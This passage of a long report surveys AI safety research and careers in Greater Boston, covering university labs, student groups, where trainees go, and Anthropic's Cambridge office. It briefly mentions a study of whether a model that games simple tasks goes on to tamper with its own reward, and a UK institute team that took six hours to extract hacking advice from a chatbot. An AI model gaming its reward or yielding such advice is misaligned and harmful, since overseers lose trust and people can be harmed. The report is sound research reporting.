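For most of these comparisons, they tested whether a researcher who already had five standard methods would get better results by adding sparse autoencoders. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of examples and then scored it on another, which kept them from trying many autoencoders and reporting only the lucky ones. Under ordinary conditions, they ended up choosing an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoders did not improve average performance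 under the difficult conditions either.

The living-room task suggests one reason. A single number in the autoencoder identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.64 on French translations. The number mostly responded to the two English words, although it had seemed to represent living rooms.

The study also shows that a new method can look better than it is when compared with a weak alternative. Probes based on autoencoders beat the standard ones on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token of a text. The share rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use every token, then fell to 8.7% when the standard probes could too. An earlier study had found a small advantage for autoencoders, but it used a single dataset and what the MIT group considered a poor standard probe.

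One result favoured the autoencoders. In a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one of the autoencoders' numbers was more accurate than a standard probe on sentences that seemed to be mislabelled. The researchers identified the wrong labels by a majority vote of three language models, so this is fairly weak evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, which may be more useful for other purposes. Still, they tested more than a hundred tasks, while most of the favourable studies they cite examined a single example.

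Only part of the credit for the project belongs to Boston. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, who led it, were at MIT but did the work through MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley. Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind in London, was the main senior author, and Tegmark gave advice.

### Harvard and the AI Risk Repository

Harvard's best-known interpretability researchers are Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. Bau spent a year as a postdoc in Wattenberg's laboratory before moving to Northeastern, and the three have continued to publish together. In a 2024 paper, they, Naomi Bashkansky and others measured how chatbots stop following their original instructions during a conversation. Bashkansky ran machine learning classes for AISST. In 2025, Wattenberg, Bau, Tegmark and others published a long survey of unsolved problems in interpretability.

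The rest of Harvard's current work is spread across efforts such as the Berkman Klein Center and Boaz Barak's course. Harvard seems to have no single laboratory devoted to alignment, which may be one reason its students often work with people at MIT and Northeastern.

MIT FutureTech's main contribution to AI safety is a catalogue called *The AI Risk Repository*. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to collect every general classification of AI risks they could find, because they had noticed that people often use one word for different dangers. "Privacy", for example, may refer to a chatbot that repeats personal details from its training data or to a government that watches its citizens. The version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 covers 74 documents and 1,725 entries.

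The repository classifies entries by cause and by effect. The classification by cause records whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The classification by effect has seven areas and covers subjects including discrimination, misinformation and weapons. If a hospital's chatbot accidentally reveals a patient's diagnosis, the cause is an AI system, the harm is unintentional and happens after deployment, and the area is privacy and security.

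Many of the documents describe the same dangers, so the total of 1,725 includes duplicates. The repository is more useful for showing which risks people tend to leave out. Only 7% of the documents discussed risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% discussed the welfare of AI systems. These percentages measure how much attention a risk has received, and a rarely mentioned one could still be serious.

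The repository also shows that a university affiliation may be a poor guide to where people work. Six of its ten authors list MIT FutureTech as an affiliation, but four of those six, including the corresponding author, also list the University of Queensland in Australia. Another author, Risto Uuk, works for FLI in Brussels.

### Mentors, doctoral places and money

The laboratories help train members of the student groups. Bau spoke at five student retreats in Essex between March 2023 and November 2025 and gave a seminar at CBAI in July 2025. Doctoral students have helped more regularly, for instance by leading discussions in the large introductory course of 2022.

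Joint research is probably the most valuable form of training, because a student learns how an experienced researcher chooses a question and checks a result. Many of the student groups' early leaders trained this way. Xander Davies, who co-founded HAIST, wrote a 2023 workshop paper with Bau on how language models keep track of variables. He also contributed to the Algorithmic Alignment Group's long critique of training models on human ratings. Oam Patel worked with Hadfield-Menell on protecting models against failures their developers have not foreseen. Sam Marks, who organised the introductory course, became a postdoc under Bau. These ambitious students might have found mentors anyway, but having three laboratories within a few miles must have made it easier.

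Doctoral places are far scarcer than places in the introductory courses. Bau lists 11 doctoral students since he joined Northeastern in 2022, or two to three a year. AISST accepts about 50 people into its technical course every semester. Most of them will not want a doctorate, but those who do also compete with applicants from around the world. Hadfield-Menell receives so many enquiries that he asks prospective students to fill in a form instead of emailing him, and he rarely meets them before MIT's formal admissions process.

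The table gives a rough idea of each group's size, funding and posts.

| Group | People | Known funding | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Alignment Group, MIT | One professor and perhaps 5 to 10 junior researchers | Unclear | PhD places |
| Bau's group, Northeastern | One professor, up to 11 doctoral students and 4 postdocs | $9 million from the NSF for NDIF, and support from Open Philanthropy | PhD places, postdoctoral posts and engineering fellowships at NDIF |
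| Tegmark's group, MIT | One professor and at least two junior researchers in 2025 | Includes an NSF graduate fellowship | PhD places |
| Wattenberg and Viégas, Harvard | Two professors and at least one doctoral student | Unclear | PhD places, and at least one postdoctoral post in the past |
| MIT FutureTech | Six researchers on the repository, four of them also at Queensland | Unclear | Research posts, some apparently shared with Queensland |

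Some of these numbers are uncertain. Bau's 11 doctoral students may include some who have graduated. The estimate for the Algorithmic Alignment Group is based on the names that recur in its publications, which suggest a small core. Stephen Casper is an author of 20 of the 31 papers the group lists for 2022 to 2025.

Among the groups whose funding is known, Bau's depends least on private donors because it has an NSF grant. Open Philanthropy still supported Bau, Marks and four of the doctoral students who worked on NDIF. Open Philanthropy also pays for many students' first reading group and may later pay for part of their doctorate.

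Nearly all the junior posts are temporary, and universities can't create many permanent ones. Bau himself was still an assistant professor in 2026, a rank American universities normally award before deciding whether to make an appointment permanent.

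## Where people trained in Boston go to work

Nobody publishes a full count of where people go after they train in AI safety in Greater Boston. The student groups, CBAI and the laboratories name some of their former members' employers, most of which are in California, and staff pages and news stories document individual careers. These sources are enough to follow 14 people by name, but not to work out what share of everyone trained in the area has left.

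### Employers without numbers

AISST displays the logos of organisations where its members have taken full-time jobs, but gives no numbers or dates. MAIA names six places where members and alumni have worked: OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project (which forecasts the course of AI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US government body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute). MAIA does not say how many people have worked at each. None of the six has its headquarters in Greater Boston.

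The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) gives a similar account of its first cohort. In its advertisement for the spring fellowship, it said that former fellows had joined Goodfire, an interpretability research company in San Francisco, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. When it later advertised for a research manager, it named Goodfire and Redwood Research, which is also in Berkeley, so the two advertisements may well describe the same people. Some fellows started their own research group, possibly in Cambridge, but CBAI gives neither the group's name nor its city.

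Kempner Institute's *Alumni* lists nine people who have left the Harvard institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, and gives new posts for seven. Five went to companies, including Meta, Apple and Microsoft, and two became professors, at Johns Hopkins and the University of British Columbia. Only Thomas Fel, who joined Goodfire, clearly went to an employer that specialises in interpretability. The institute is not a safety laboratory, so its list mainly shows that safety organisations compete with much richer companies for people with these skills.

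The most systematic data cover fellowships elsewhere. Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS in Berkeley but not CBAI's. He estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them for nonprofits. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Another 11% or so had gone on to a second fellowship, which suggests that one is often not enough to get a job.

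Clay's estimate that 80% of fellows stay in AI safety is probably too high. He judged what counted as AI safety work without a formal definition. He also found people through LinkedIn, where those who have left the field have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship, and his sample included some current fellows. If the figure did hold for CBAI, 12 people from a cohort of 15 would stay in the field, but Clay did not report which cities people worked in, so it is unclear how many of the 12 would work in the Boston area.

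### Fourteen careers

AISST's review of its members' work in summer 2024 is the best source on individuals because it covers a whole group at one time. Luke Bailey had graduated from Harvard and started a doctorate at Stanford. Benjamin Edelman had just finished his doctorate and was about to join the US AI Safety Institute on a fellowship. Eddie Zhang was on leave from his Harvard doctorate to work at OpenAI. According to AISST, Sam Marks had already moved to Anthropic.

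Nikola Jurković, then AISST's deputy director, interned at METR that summer, working on tests of what frontier models can do without human help. METR's page *Nikola Jurkovic* now lists him as a member of its technical staff. When METR (2026) advertised for an infrastructure engineer, it offered only Berkeley as a location.

Naomi Bashkansky, who was the student group's technical director, also met employers in other cities before she finished at Harvard. In 2024 she had a short fellowship in Berkeley and a summer internship at the US AI Safety Institute, and in January 2025 she started a residency at OpenAI in the Bay Area.

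Xander Davies, who co-founded HAIST, chose between a government job and an industry job, neither of them in Boston. He moved to Britain to join the UK AI Security Institute instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He leads a team that attacks the safeguards of AI systems and reports the weaknesses to the companies. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. He is also a doctoral student at Oxford, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. The institute pays its staff, apart from senior leaders, no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down far larger sums from AI companies.

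Some people worked for organizations elsewhere while studying at MIT. Stephen Casper was a research resident at the British institute while he was a doctoral student, according to *Stephen CASPER* (2025), a profile from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI. An FLI fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin funded him, so some of FLI's money does reach a laboratory in Cambridge. Gatlen Culp helped run MAIA and worked as a contractor for METR while he was an undergraduate, according to ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*.

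Claudio Mayrink Verdun, a former Harvard postdoc, stayed in the area and is now a research manager for CBAI's fellows. In *mentorship*, he also describes his work as AISST's technical development lead and as an instructor at MAIA.

In the table, an asterisk means the place is the employer's main location, because the person's own location is not on record. The year is when the post began or when a source first mentions it.

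| Person | Role in Greater Boston | Next post | Place | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xander Davies | Harvard student, co-founder of HAIST | UK AI Security Institute | London | By 2026 |
| Sam Marks | Harvard doctorate, Northeastern postdoc | Anthropic | San Francisco* | By 2024 |
| Nikola Jurković | Harvard student, deputy director of AISST | METR | Berkeley* | 2024, as an intern |
| Naomi Bashkansky | Harvard student, technical director of HAIST | OpenAI | Bay Area | 2025 |
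| Luke Bailey | Harvard student, AISST member | Doctorate at Stanford | Stanford | 2024 |
| Benjamin Edelman | Harvard doctorate, AISST member | US AI Safety Institute | Washington area* | 2024 |
| Eddie Zhang | Harvard doctoral student, AISST member | OpenAI, on leave | San Francisco* | By 2024 |
| Alice Blair | MIT student | Center for AI Safety | San Francisco* | By 2025 |
| Trenton Bricken | Harvard doctorate | Anthropic | San Francisco* | Undated |
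| Thomas Fel | Kempner research fellow, Harvard | Goodfire | San Francisco* | 2024 or later |
| Stephen Casper | MIT doctoral student | UK AI Security Institute, alongside his doctorate | Cambridge and London* | By 2025 |
| Gatlen Culp | MIT student, MAIA executive | METR contractor, alongside his degree | Cambridge and Berkeley* | By 2025 |
| Claudio Mayrink Verdun | Harvard postdoc, AISST member | CBAI | Cambridge | Undated |
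| Steven Byrnes | Harvard postdoc, then physicist at Draper | Independent research, later Astera | Unclear | 2021 |

Ten of the 14 took jobs with organisations or universities outside Greater Boston. Eight of those jobs are in the Bay Area, one is in London and one is near Washington, but seven of the ten locations are based only on the employer's main office, and the person may work elsewhere. Anthropic already had some staff in Cambridge before its 2026 lease, so Marks or Bricken could in principle work there.

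Four of the ten went to frontier labs and two to nonprofits, whereas Clay found that most fellows still in the field worked for nonprofits. The jobs also involve different kinds of work. Blair is a technical writer, while Bricken, according to The Transmitter's *Trenton Bricken*, works on getting Anthropic's model Claude to detect misalignment automatically.

These 14 people are not a representative sample, so ten out of 14 does not estimate how many people leave the area. The names come from staff pages, newspapers and a student group's celebration of its members' papers, where people who gave up on the field seldom appear. The staff pages of well-known safety organisations also over-represent people who left, because most of these organisations are elsewhere. Even some prominent members are missing. Gabriel Wu, AISST's director in 2024, is left out because he was only planning a career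 in AI safety when Harvard Magazine profiled the group.

A better sample would start with everyone who was in a group at a given time. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, from December 2022, names Trevor Levin, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Oam Patel and Eric Michaud among the organisers of that autumn's programmes. Somebody at HAIST or MAIA could ask every organiser and member from that term where they work now, including those who went into finance or medicine. With fewer than a hundred people to contact, this would take a few days.

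The table also includes few people in law and policy, who publish fewer papers and have less distinctive job titles. The founders of the Institute for Law & AI met as students at Harvard Law School, according to the Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy*. The institute now runs research fellowships.

The sample has faults, but it includes nobody who clearly moved from training into a lasting safety research job in Greater Boston. Mayrink Verdun comes closest, but his job at CBAI is to support other people's research. Byrnes may be an exception. He spent nine years in the area as a physicist, three at Harvard and six at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory, before he turned to AI safety full-time in March 2021. He lived on grants at first and now works for Astera, so he may never have needed a local employer.

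Some of this movement is normal in academia, because university labs everywhere send most of their junior researchers elsewhere and hire from one another. Five members left Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI for places including Oregon State University, ETH Zurich and Google (CHAI, 2021). One of the five, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, became an assistant professor at MIT and is one of Boston's main alignment researchers. The Bay Area also has many safety employers outside its universities, so people who leave a lab there can often stay nearby.

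### Sam Marks's route to Anthropic

Marks passed through several of the local institutions. He began as a pure mathematician at Harvard, where he wrote his doctorate on number theory under Mark Kisin.

Sam Marks's first safety research programme took him to California. MATS's *Sam Marks* places him in its summer 2022 cohort of 31 fellows, who spent five weeks online and then eight weeks in Berkeley. Their seven mentors came from organisations such as OpenAI and MIRI. Greater Boston had no equivalent then, since CBAI ran its first research fellowship three years later. But he came back, and that autumn organised the large introductory course for HAIST and MAIA.

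Marks received his doctorate in May 2023 and became a postdoc with David Bau at Northeastern. He had changed from number theory to interpretability without leaving the area for more than a summer. In summer 2024 alone, he contributed to five papers. One of them tested whether a model that learns to game simple tasks will go on to tamper with its own reward.

By that autumn Marks was at Anthropic, where he now leads a team that works on honesty, auditing models for misalignment and better oversight. In Boston he had earned a doctorate, taken up a new subject and held a paid research post. He left local employment when he moved from a temporary post to a long-term one. A professorship would have been the obvious way to stay, but he may have preferred Anthropic to any job in Boston.

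Undergraduates often reach this point sooner. Jurković found his future employer during a summer internship, a year before he graduated. People finishing a CBAI fellowship can apply for Anthropic's fellowship, which pays $3,850 a week, about three and a half times CBAI's summer rate. The Anthropic fellowship's shared workspaces are in Berkeley and London. Some fellows apparently work elsewhere, since Anthropic also quotes the stipend in Canadian dollars, but anyone who stayed in Cambridge would miss much of the daily contact with other researchers.

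### Students who left before graduating

In August 2025 Forbes reported that fear of advanced AI was driving students at Harvard and MIT to drop out. The story spread quickly, mainly through the case of Alice Blair, who had entered MIT in 2023. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she said, as quoted in Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at mental tasks in general. Blair thought that building it the current way would lead to human extinction in a large majority of scenarios. She left MIT for the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return.

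Forbes also interviewed Jurković, who had already graduated from Harvard. He argued instead that if AI is going to automate a student's future career by the end of the decade, each year in college takes a year from a short working life. He guessed that AGI was about four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. His argument holds even if AI turns out to be safe, and it applies to a future accountant as much as to a safety researcher.

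Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and industry critic, told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years because problems such as reasoning errors and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, remained unsolved. He also thought extinction far-fetched. If he is right, students who give up their degrees to work on an AI emergency would have had time to graduate before any such emergency arrived.

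Marcus's argument about reasoning errors has weakened since then. By May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could quickly complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours, according to The New York Times. This makes it more plausible that AGI will arrive soon. It gives much less support to Blair's belief that AGI would probably kill everyone, which depends on both when AGI arrives and whether people can control it.

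Whether many students acted on these fears is unclear. Landymore names one student who left, Blair, and gives no total. Hooper, an opinion blogger, still wrote of an "exodus" and used Blair as his example. Showing that there was one would require data on how many students leave Harvard and MIT each year and why, compared with the years before ChatGPT.

Students also leave for reasons other than fear. In 2024 The Harvard Crimson interviewed a student named Hiremath who had left after his second year to work on Mercor, a start-up that had raised more than $3.6 million. He said both that he had dropped out and that he was on indefinite leave. Zhang's leave from his doctorate to work at OpenAI may also have been an ordinary career move.

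*Young Entrepreneurs Put College on Hold*, by Guan and Jain, explains that in 2011 Harvard students could return to finish their degrees after an absence of any length. If that policy still applies, a student can take leave to work at a safety organisation in Berkeley for a year or two and then come back to finish the degree.

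## Who employs AI safety researchers in Greater Boston

At least seven people have lasting, salaried AI safety research jobs in Greater Boston, and six of them are professors. The real number is probably higher but is uncertain, partly because no public source shows how many of Anthropic's more than 50 Cambridge employees work on safety.

### A count by type of employer

| Employer | Lasting research jobs | Other jobs in AI safety |
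|---|---|---|
| Universities | Six professors, possibly a few research staff | About 25 doctoral and postdoctoral posts, all fixed-term |
| Nonprofits | SecureBio, not counted | CBAI's staff, who mostly support other people's research |
| Companies | Unknown at Anthropic; Google and OpenAI not counted | Unknown |
| Organisations elsewhere with remote staff | At least one | Possibly some of FLI's staff |

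The professors are Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Max Tegmark at MIT, David Bau at Northeastern, and Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Boaz Barak at Harvard. Counting all six is generous, because Tegmark also chairs FLI, Bau's post is not yet permanent, and Barak has a second job at OpenAI. But the count excludes professors who write about safety only occasionally, as well as the engineers at NDIF and the staff of MIT FutureTech, some of whom may have open-ended contracts. Doctoral students and postdocs outnumber the professors by about four to one.

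The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) has support staff including an events lead, who organises workshops and has to work in the Cambridge office. CBAI advertised that job at $80,000 to $100,000 a year and was willing to pay much more for the right person. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has no Boston office and doesn't publish where its 38 people live.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Cambridge, is probably the most important nonprofit missing from the count. Some of its staff test whether AI models could help somebody make a biological weapon, which clearly counts as AI safety research. Others work on detecting dangerous pathogens, so adding SecureBio's total headcount would overstate the number of AI safety researchers.

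Remote staff are easy to miss because their employers are based elsewhere. The table includes only one, Steven Byrnes, the former Draper physicist. He works on AI safety for Astera and describes himself on his website as a Boston-area physicist.

A few dozen people may have some professional involvement in the field. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, held an evening of short talks in Cambridge with CBAI and two other organisations. The event was mainly for AI safety professionals, and 41 people went, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Boston*. Many of them could have been doctoral students or organisers. But there was also a waiting list, so the size of the room may have limited attendance.

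Google and OpenAI could change the number of known lasting safety jobs in the area more than any nonprofit could. Google and Amazon each employ several thousand people in Massachusetts, according to Stirm Group's early 2026 article *These AI startups just made a major bet on Boston’s tech talent*. If even one in a thousand of Google's local employees worked on safety, the number of known lasting jobs could nearly double. OpenAI has at least one researcher with a post in the area, Barak, who works for the company as a second job.

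### Anthropic's Cambridge office

Anthropic was hiring in Cambridge well before it had its own office there. Its staff worked in a WeWork shared office in Central Square. In early 2026, LinkedIn listed more than 25 Anthropic employees in Massachusetts, several of them with new doctorates from MIT or Harvard. By September it listed more than 50, although the real growth may have been slower because LinkedIn misses people who haven't updated their profiles.

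On 8 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would lease 24,000 square feet at One Kendall Square. The office has room for 120 people, about 70 more than the company already had in Cambridge.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, called Cambridge "a natural place for Anthropic to put down roots" in a statement quoted by Cambridge Day. She said that some of the world's leading life scientists were using Claude there and that more than a million people across Massachusetts used the company's products. Both points are about customers, and in the quoted part of her statement she did not mention safety research or the universities that train people to do it.

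Little is public about what the local staff do. According to Stirm Group, most of them were developing technology in early 2026. Richard Tibbetts, one of the senior people in Cambridge, was leading two teams that worked on new user interfaces and on features that let Claude carry out tasks by itself. This is product work rather than safety research, though engineers who build such features do have to think about what an AI agent should be allowed to do.

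Anthropic has at least considered employing safety researchers in Boston. Around April 2024, its job advertisement *Team Manager, Interpretability* offered a salary of $320,000 to $485,000 to manage an interpretability team. The company strongly preferred San Francisco but was open to candidates in Boston, New York, Seattle or London.

Other advertisements were less flexible. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, online in January 2026, listed San Francisco as the only location. For another job that favored some familiarity with interpretability, Anthropic expected the employee to be in the San Francisco office three days a week. Even Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Life Sciences* (2026), first published three months before Amodei praised Cambridge's life scientists, was for an on-site job in San Francisco.

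Four advertisements are too few to show that Anthropic has a policy, and it may well make exceptions for people it particularly wants. The company generally expects employees to spend at least a quarter of their time in one of its offices. A permanent office with spare desks makes that easier for a safety researcher who lives in Boston, if their team doesn't require them to work in San Francisco.

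### What city officials thought

Cambridge officials discussed the lease mainly in terms of taxes and jobs. Jeremy Warnick, the city's director of media relations, said the city was "very excited" and that Anthropic's expansion confirmed Cambridge as one of the best places for AI and quantum companies. The city has a financial interest in such tenants because empty offices and laboratories can lower property values and therefore tax revenue. City manager Yi-An Huang had told Cambridge Day earlier in the year that Cambridge was getting close to the legal limit on its commercial property taxes.

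Jivan Sobrinho-Wheeler, a city councillor, disputed that Anthropic would be good for the local economy, describing it as a company that itself expects AI to put people out of work. He used the news to argue for a Cambridge Jobs Training Trust, following a model from Boston and Somerville, where developers of large commercial properties pay a fee towards job training. He and another councillor, Patty Nolan, learned of the lease from the headlines. The city's economic development staff had already heard from contacts in state government and the property business that a deal was near.

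Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, drew attention away from the announcement that evening by writing on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If he is right, Anthropic has a strong reason to hire more alignment researchers, in Cambridge or anywhere else. Neither Amodei nor the city officials made that connection in the remarks the newspaper quoted.

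### The comparison with London and New York

Anthropic has been much more specific about its safety staff in London. In April 2026 Pip White, who runs its business in Britain and nearby countries, wrote on LinkedIn that more than 200 employees were based in London. About 60 of them were AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). Anthropic's entire staff in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is roughly as large as that group of researchers.

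| Location | Anthropic staff | Date | Room in the new office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | More than 50 | September 2026 | 120 |
| London | More than 200 | April 2026 | About 800 |
| New York | About 500 | July 2026 | 1,700 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1,300 | January 2026 | Unclear |

Anthropic's Cambridge office seems likely to have only a handful of safety researchers, and it may have none. Most of the evidence about the office concerns products and customers, whereas Anthropic was expanding in London partly to do more research and safety work. If safety researchers made up the same share of staff as in London, about 30%, which is probably too high for Cambridge, there would be 15 of them now and 36 in a full office. Fifteen would more than triple the number of known lasting safety research jobs in Greater Boston.

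The New York office is growing faster than either. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it would double its staff there to 1,000 by the end of the year, and it leased a 16-storey building, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026). The plan would add about 500 people in six months, roughly seven times as many as the company has room to add in Cambridge. These figures cover all kinds of staff, so they don't show where Anthropic does its safety research.

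San Francisco remains by far Anthropic's largest site. In January 2026, more than half of the company's 2,500 employees worked in the Bay Area, according to SFist's *Anthropic signs lease for entire 27 story downtown tower* (2026). Anthropic had just leased all 420,000 square feet of a downtown San Francisco tower, more than 17 times the space it later took at One Kendall Square. When it expanded in Seattle, it had engineering jobs open there, in New York and in San Francisco, according to GeekWire's *Anthropic expands in Seattle as AI boom offers hope*, which did not mention Boston.

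London also has more AI companies around Anthropic's office. OpenAI planned a permanent office there for 544 people and wanted to make it the company's largest research hub outside the United States, Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT. AI companies leased 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). A safety researcher who leaves one London employer can therefore look for work at several others.

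Cambridge has started to attract other AI companies. Adams (2026) reported in *AI Software Developer Inks 52K SF Cambridge Lease* that another AI software developer leased 52,000 square feet on the same campus as Anthropic later in September. That is more than twice Anthropic's space, but a software company's arrival may not create any safety jobs. Roy Hirshland of the property firm Savills wondered in early 2026 whether small offices like Anthropic's were only footholds for recruiting local graduates or would eventually grow as large as Google's and Amazon's. With space for 120 people, Anthropic's office is still much closer to a foothold.

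Recent graduates may also find the new jobs hard to get. A smaller share of Anthropic's technical vacancies are now for junior staff, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The change came as employees handed more work to AI agents, which by August 2026 were working six hours for every human hour. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise and the ability to carry out a plan.

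This probably favours someone with a doctorate from Bau's laboratory over an undergraduate who has taken an eight-week course, because a doctoral student has spent years choosing questions and deciding which results to believe. Anthropic is growing so fast that it could still hire more junior people each year while reducing their share.

### The plan for a shared office

A shared office can support researchers whose employers will never open a branch in Boston. Remote staff could work beside other people in the field, and small organisations could rent a few desks. In *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?*, Topaz and Covarrubias (2025), who were organising one such project, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether they would use it. The post, dated 17 March 2025, also advertised a job at Kairos, a small nonprofit that works to reduce existential risk from AI.

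The proposed office was in Harvard Square, two minutes' walk from the subway. It had 36 desks and 24 rooms, mostly private offices. The organisers mainly wanted professionals in AI safety, policy or security, including people willing to move to Boston. They also expected some students and professors, and thought the space would suit research fellowships and organisations without an office. They planned to charge organisations standard rates and to be more flexible with academics and others on small budgets, much as similar offices do in Berkeley (Constellation) and London (LISA).

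The organisers had not yet committed to a lease, and asked potential users to fill in a form to see whether there was enough demand. This was a sensible first step but a weak test, because respondents committed to nothing and the organisers had not settled on prices. Thirty-six desks was also a lot for Boston. Filling them would have taken almost as many people as attended BlueDot's meet-up, and many local researchers already had a desk at a university or with CBAI.

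A similar project did open in Toronto. Trajectory Labs, a nonprofit with funding from Open Philanthropy, has run an office there since January 2025, and more than 30 people use it. This suggests that a city can support a shared office without being one of the field's main centres, at least when a donor helps with the cost.

An earlier, more ambitious plan was for an office in Harvard Square. Ahmid and Michel, who worked for the effective altruist organisation EV, expected to open it in the first half of 2023. It would have combined an effective altruist outreach space with a professional shared office for people from several fields. This was apparently the project for which Open Philanthropy had recommended $7.6 million before putting the grant under review. Readers kept asking for updates in the comments under the announcement.

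It is unclear whether the office proposed in 2025 ever opened. The organisers expected people to move in by late summer or early autumn of that year. Kairos told applicants for a remote job that they could work from any AI safety office in Berkeley, London or Boston. But this seems to have been the job advertised in the March post, and that job was due to start in May or June, before the new office could have opened. *There should be more AI safety hubs*, an essay on LessWrong, also mentions Boston when discussing cities with offices that welcome AI safety researchers. Both mentions of Boston could refer to the space that CBAI already shares with the student groups in Harvard Square.

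## Why most employers grew up elsewhere

Boston's lack of AI safety employers has at least six possible explanations, and most are partly true. But a fact about Boston explains little if it is also true of Berkeley or London, where employers did appear. Comparisons between cities are therefore the most useful evidence, although there are few cities to compare and they differ in many ways.

### Early organisations that followed their donors

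MIRI, the Bay Area's oldest AI safety organisation, started in Georgia in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and moved to Silicon Valley in 2005. The institute said in its announcement, which Ruby quotes, that it expected the move to help it stay in touch with donors and find staff and collaborators. GiveWell also moved closer to its donors when it left New York in 2013.

In economic theory, other organisations then follow because employers who need a rare skill attract workers who have it, and those workers attract more employers. Alfred Marshall described this process in 1890. *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson, 1999) points out that the theory explains why employers gather in one place but not which place they choose. A small accident may determine the location, which then becomes hard to change.

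If the theory applies to AI safety, organisations should stay in the Bay Area even when they could save money by leaving. Around 2021, MIRI considered moving to Bellingham, a small city in Washington State with cheaper housing, but it stayed, apparently because it did not want to lose the community around it. 80,000 Hours is a counterexample, since it moved to Britain after about three years there.

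The early moves may have mattered less than they seem to. Google, Stanford and Berkeley were already in the Bay Area, and AI safety organisations would probably have gathered there even if MIRI had stayed in Georgia. Still, MIRI and GiveWell moved there before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. They went to be near donors, many of whom had presumably made their money in the local technology industry.

FLI was Boston's first organisation with comparable donors. It launched nine years after MIRI's move and did no research of its own, so it gave research employers little reason to settle nearby.

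### Frontier models and the people who train them

A researcher who wants to know why a new model behaves badly needs access to its internals, computing power for experiments and, often, help from the people who trained it. Frontier labs can offer all three. If these needs determine where the jobs are, safety researchers should cluster near the labs' main offices, while research on open-weight models should be more spread out.

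Both predictions are broadly correct. The labs' home cities, San Francisco and London, have the most safety jobs. The MIT and Northeastern groups do much of their work on models that anyone can download.

Computing power alone is a poor reason to live in San Francisco, because researchers reach data centres over a network. Northeastern runs NDIF, for example, but the project's main computers are in Illinois. The costs and skills needed to train a large model probably matter more. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* (2023) argues that these requirements keep the building of large models in established centres, even if cheaper tools let people adapt finished models anywhere. Nearly a quarter of the generative AI jobs that American employers advertised in the year to July 2023 were in the Bay Area.

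However, safety researchers do not have to work near the people who train the models. Anthropic has about 60 safety researchers in London, more than 5,000 miles from its headquarters. The UK AI Security Institute builds no frontier models but tests those of American companies, which have reasons to cooperate with a national government. METR and Redwood Research are not frontier labs either, though both are in Berkeley, a short train ride from several frontier labs.

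A lab could therefore have put a safety team in Boston at any time, and in 2024 Anthropic was open to basing an interpretability manager there. But a second research site needs enough experienced people to staff it, and London had them because Google DeepMind had been hiring there for years.

### Money for teaching and money for research

Donors pay for most nonprofit AI safety work, so their choices could have determined the kind of work each city does. On this view, Boston has many courses and few research jobs because donors funded that mix, and a large grant for a permanent research group would have changed it.

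Grant records are consistent with this explanation. Open Philanthropy's known grants to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) paid mostly for teaching and the student groups, and none funded a permanent research post. The Future of Life Institute's first grant competition sent far more money to the Bay Area than to Greater Boston.

Causation could also run the other way, with donors responding to where people already were. Donors have to fund undergraduate outreach near universities, and those who want results from experienced researchers will look where such researchers already work. Open Philanthropy supported research in Boston when it found a suitable group, such as Bau's at Northeastern, and was initially willing to pay for a large professional office in Harvard Square.

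Rejected funding applications would be the best evidence that donors contributed to the shortage of employers. If several capable teams had asked for money to start a research organisation in Cambridge, and donors had told them to teach students or move to Berkeley, the donors would bear much of the responsibility. No such case is publicly known. If nobody applied, the area lacked founders rather than money.

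Donors' choices also can't explain where the largest employers are. The frontier labs could have opened offices in Boston without a grant.

### Universities that train more people than they keep

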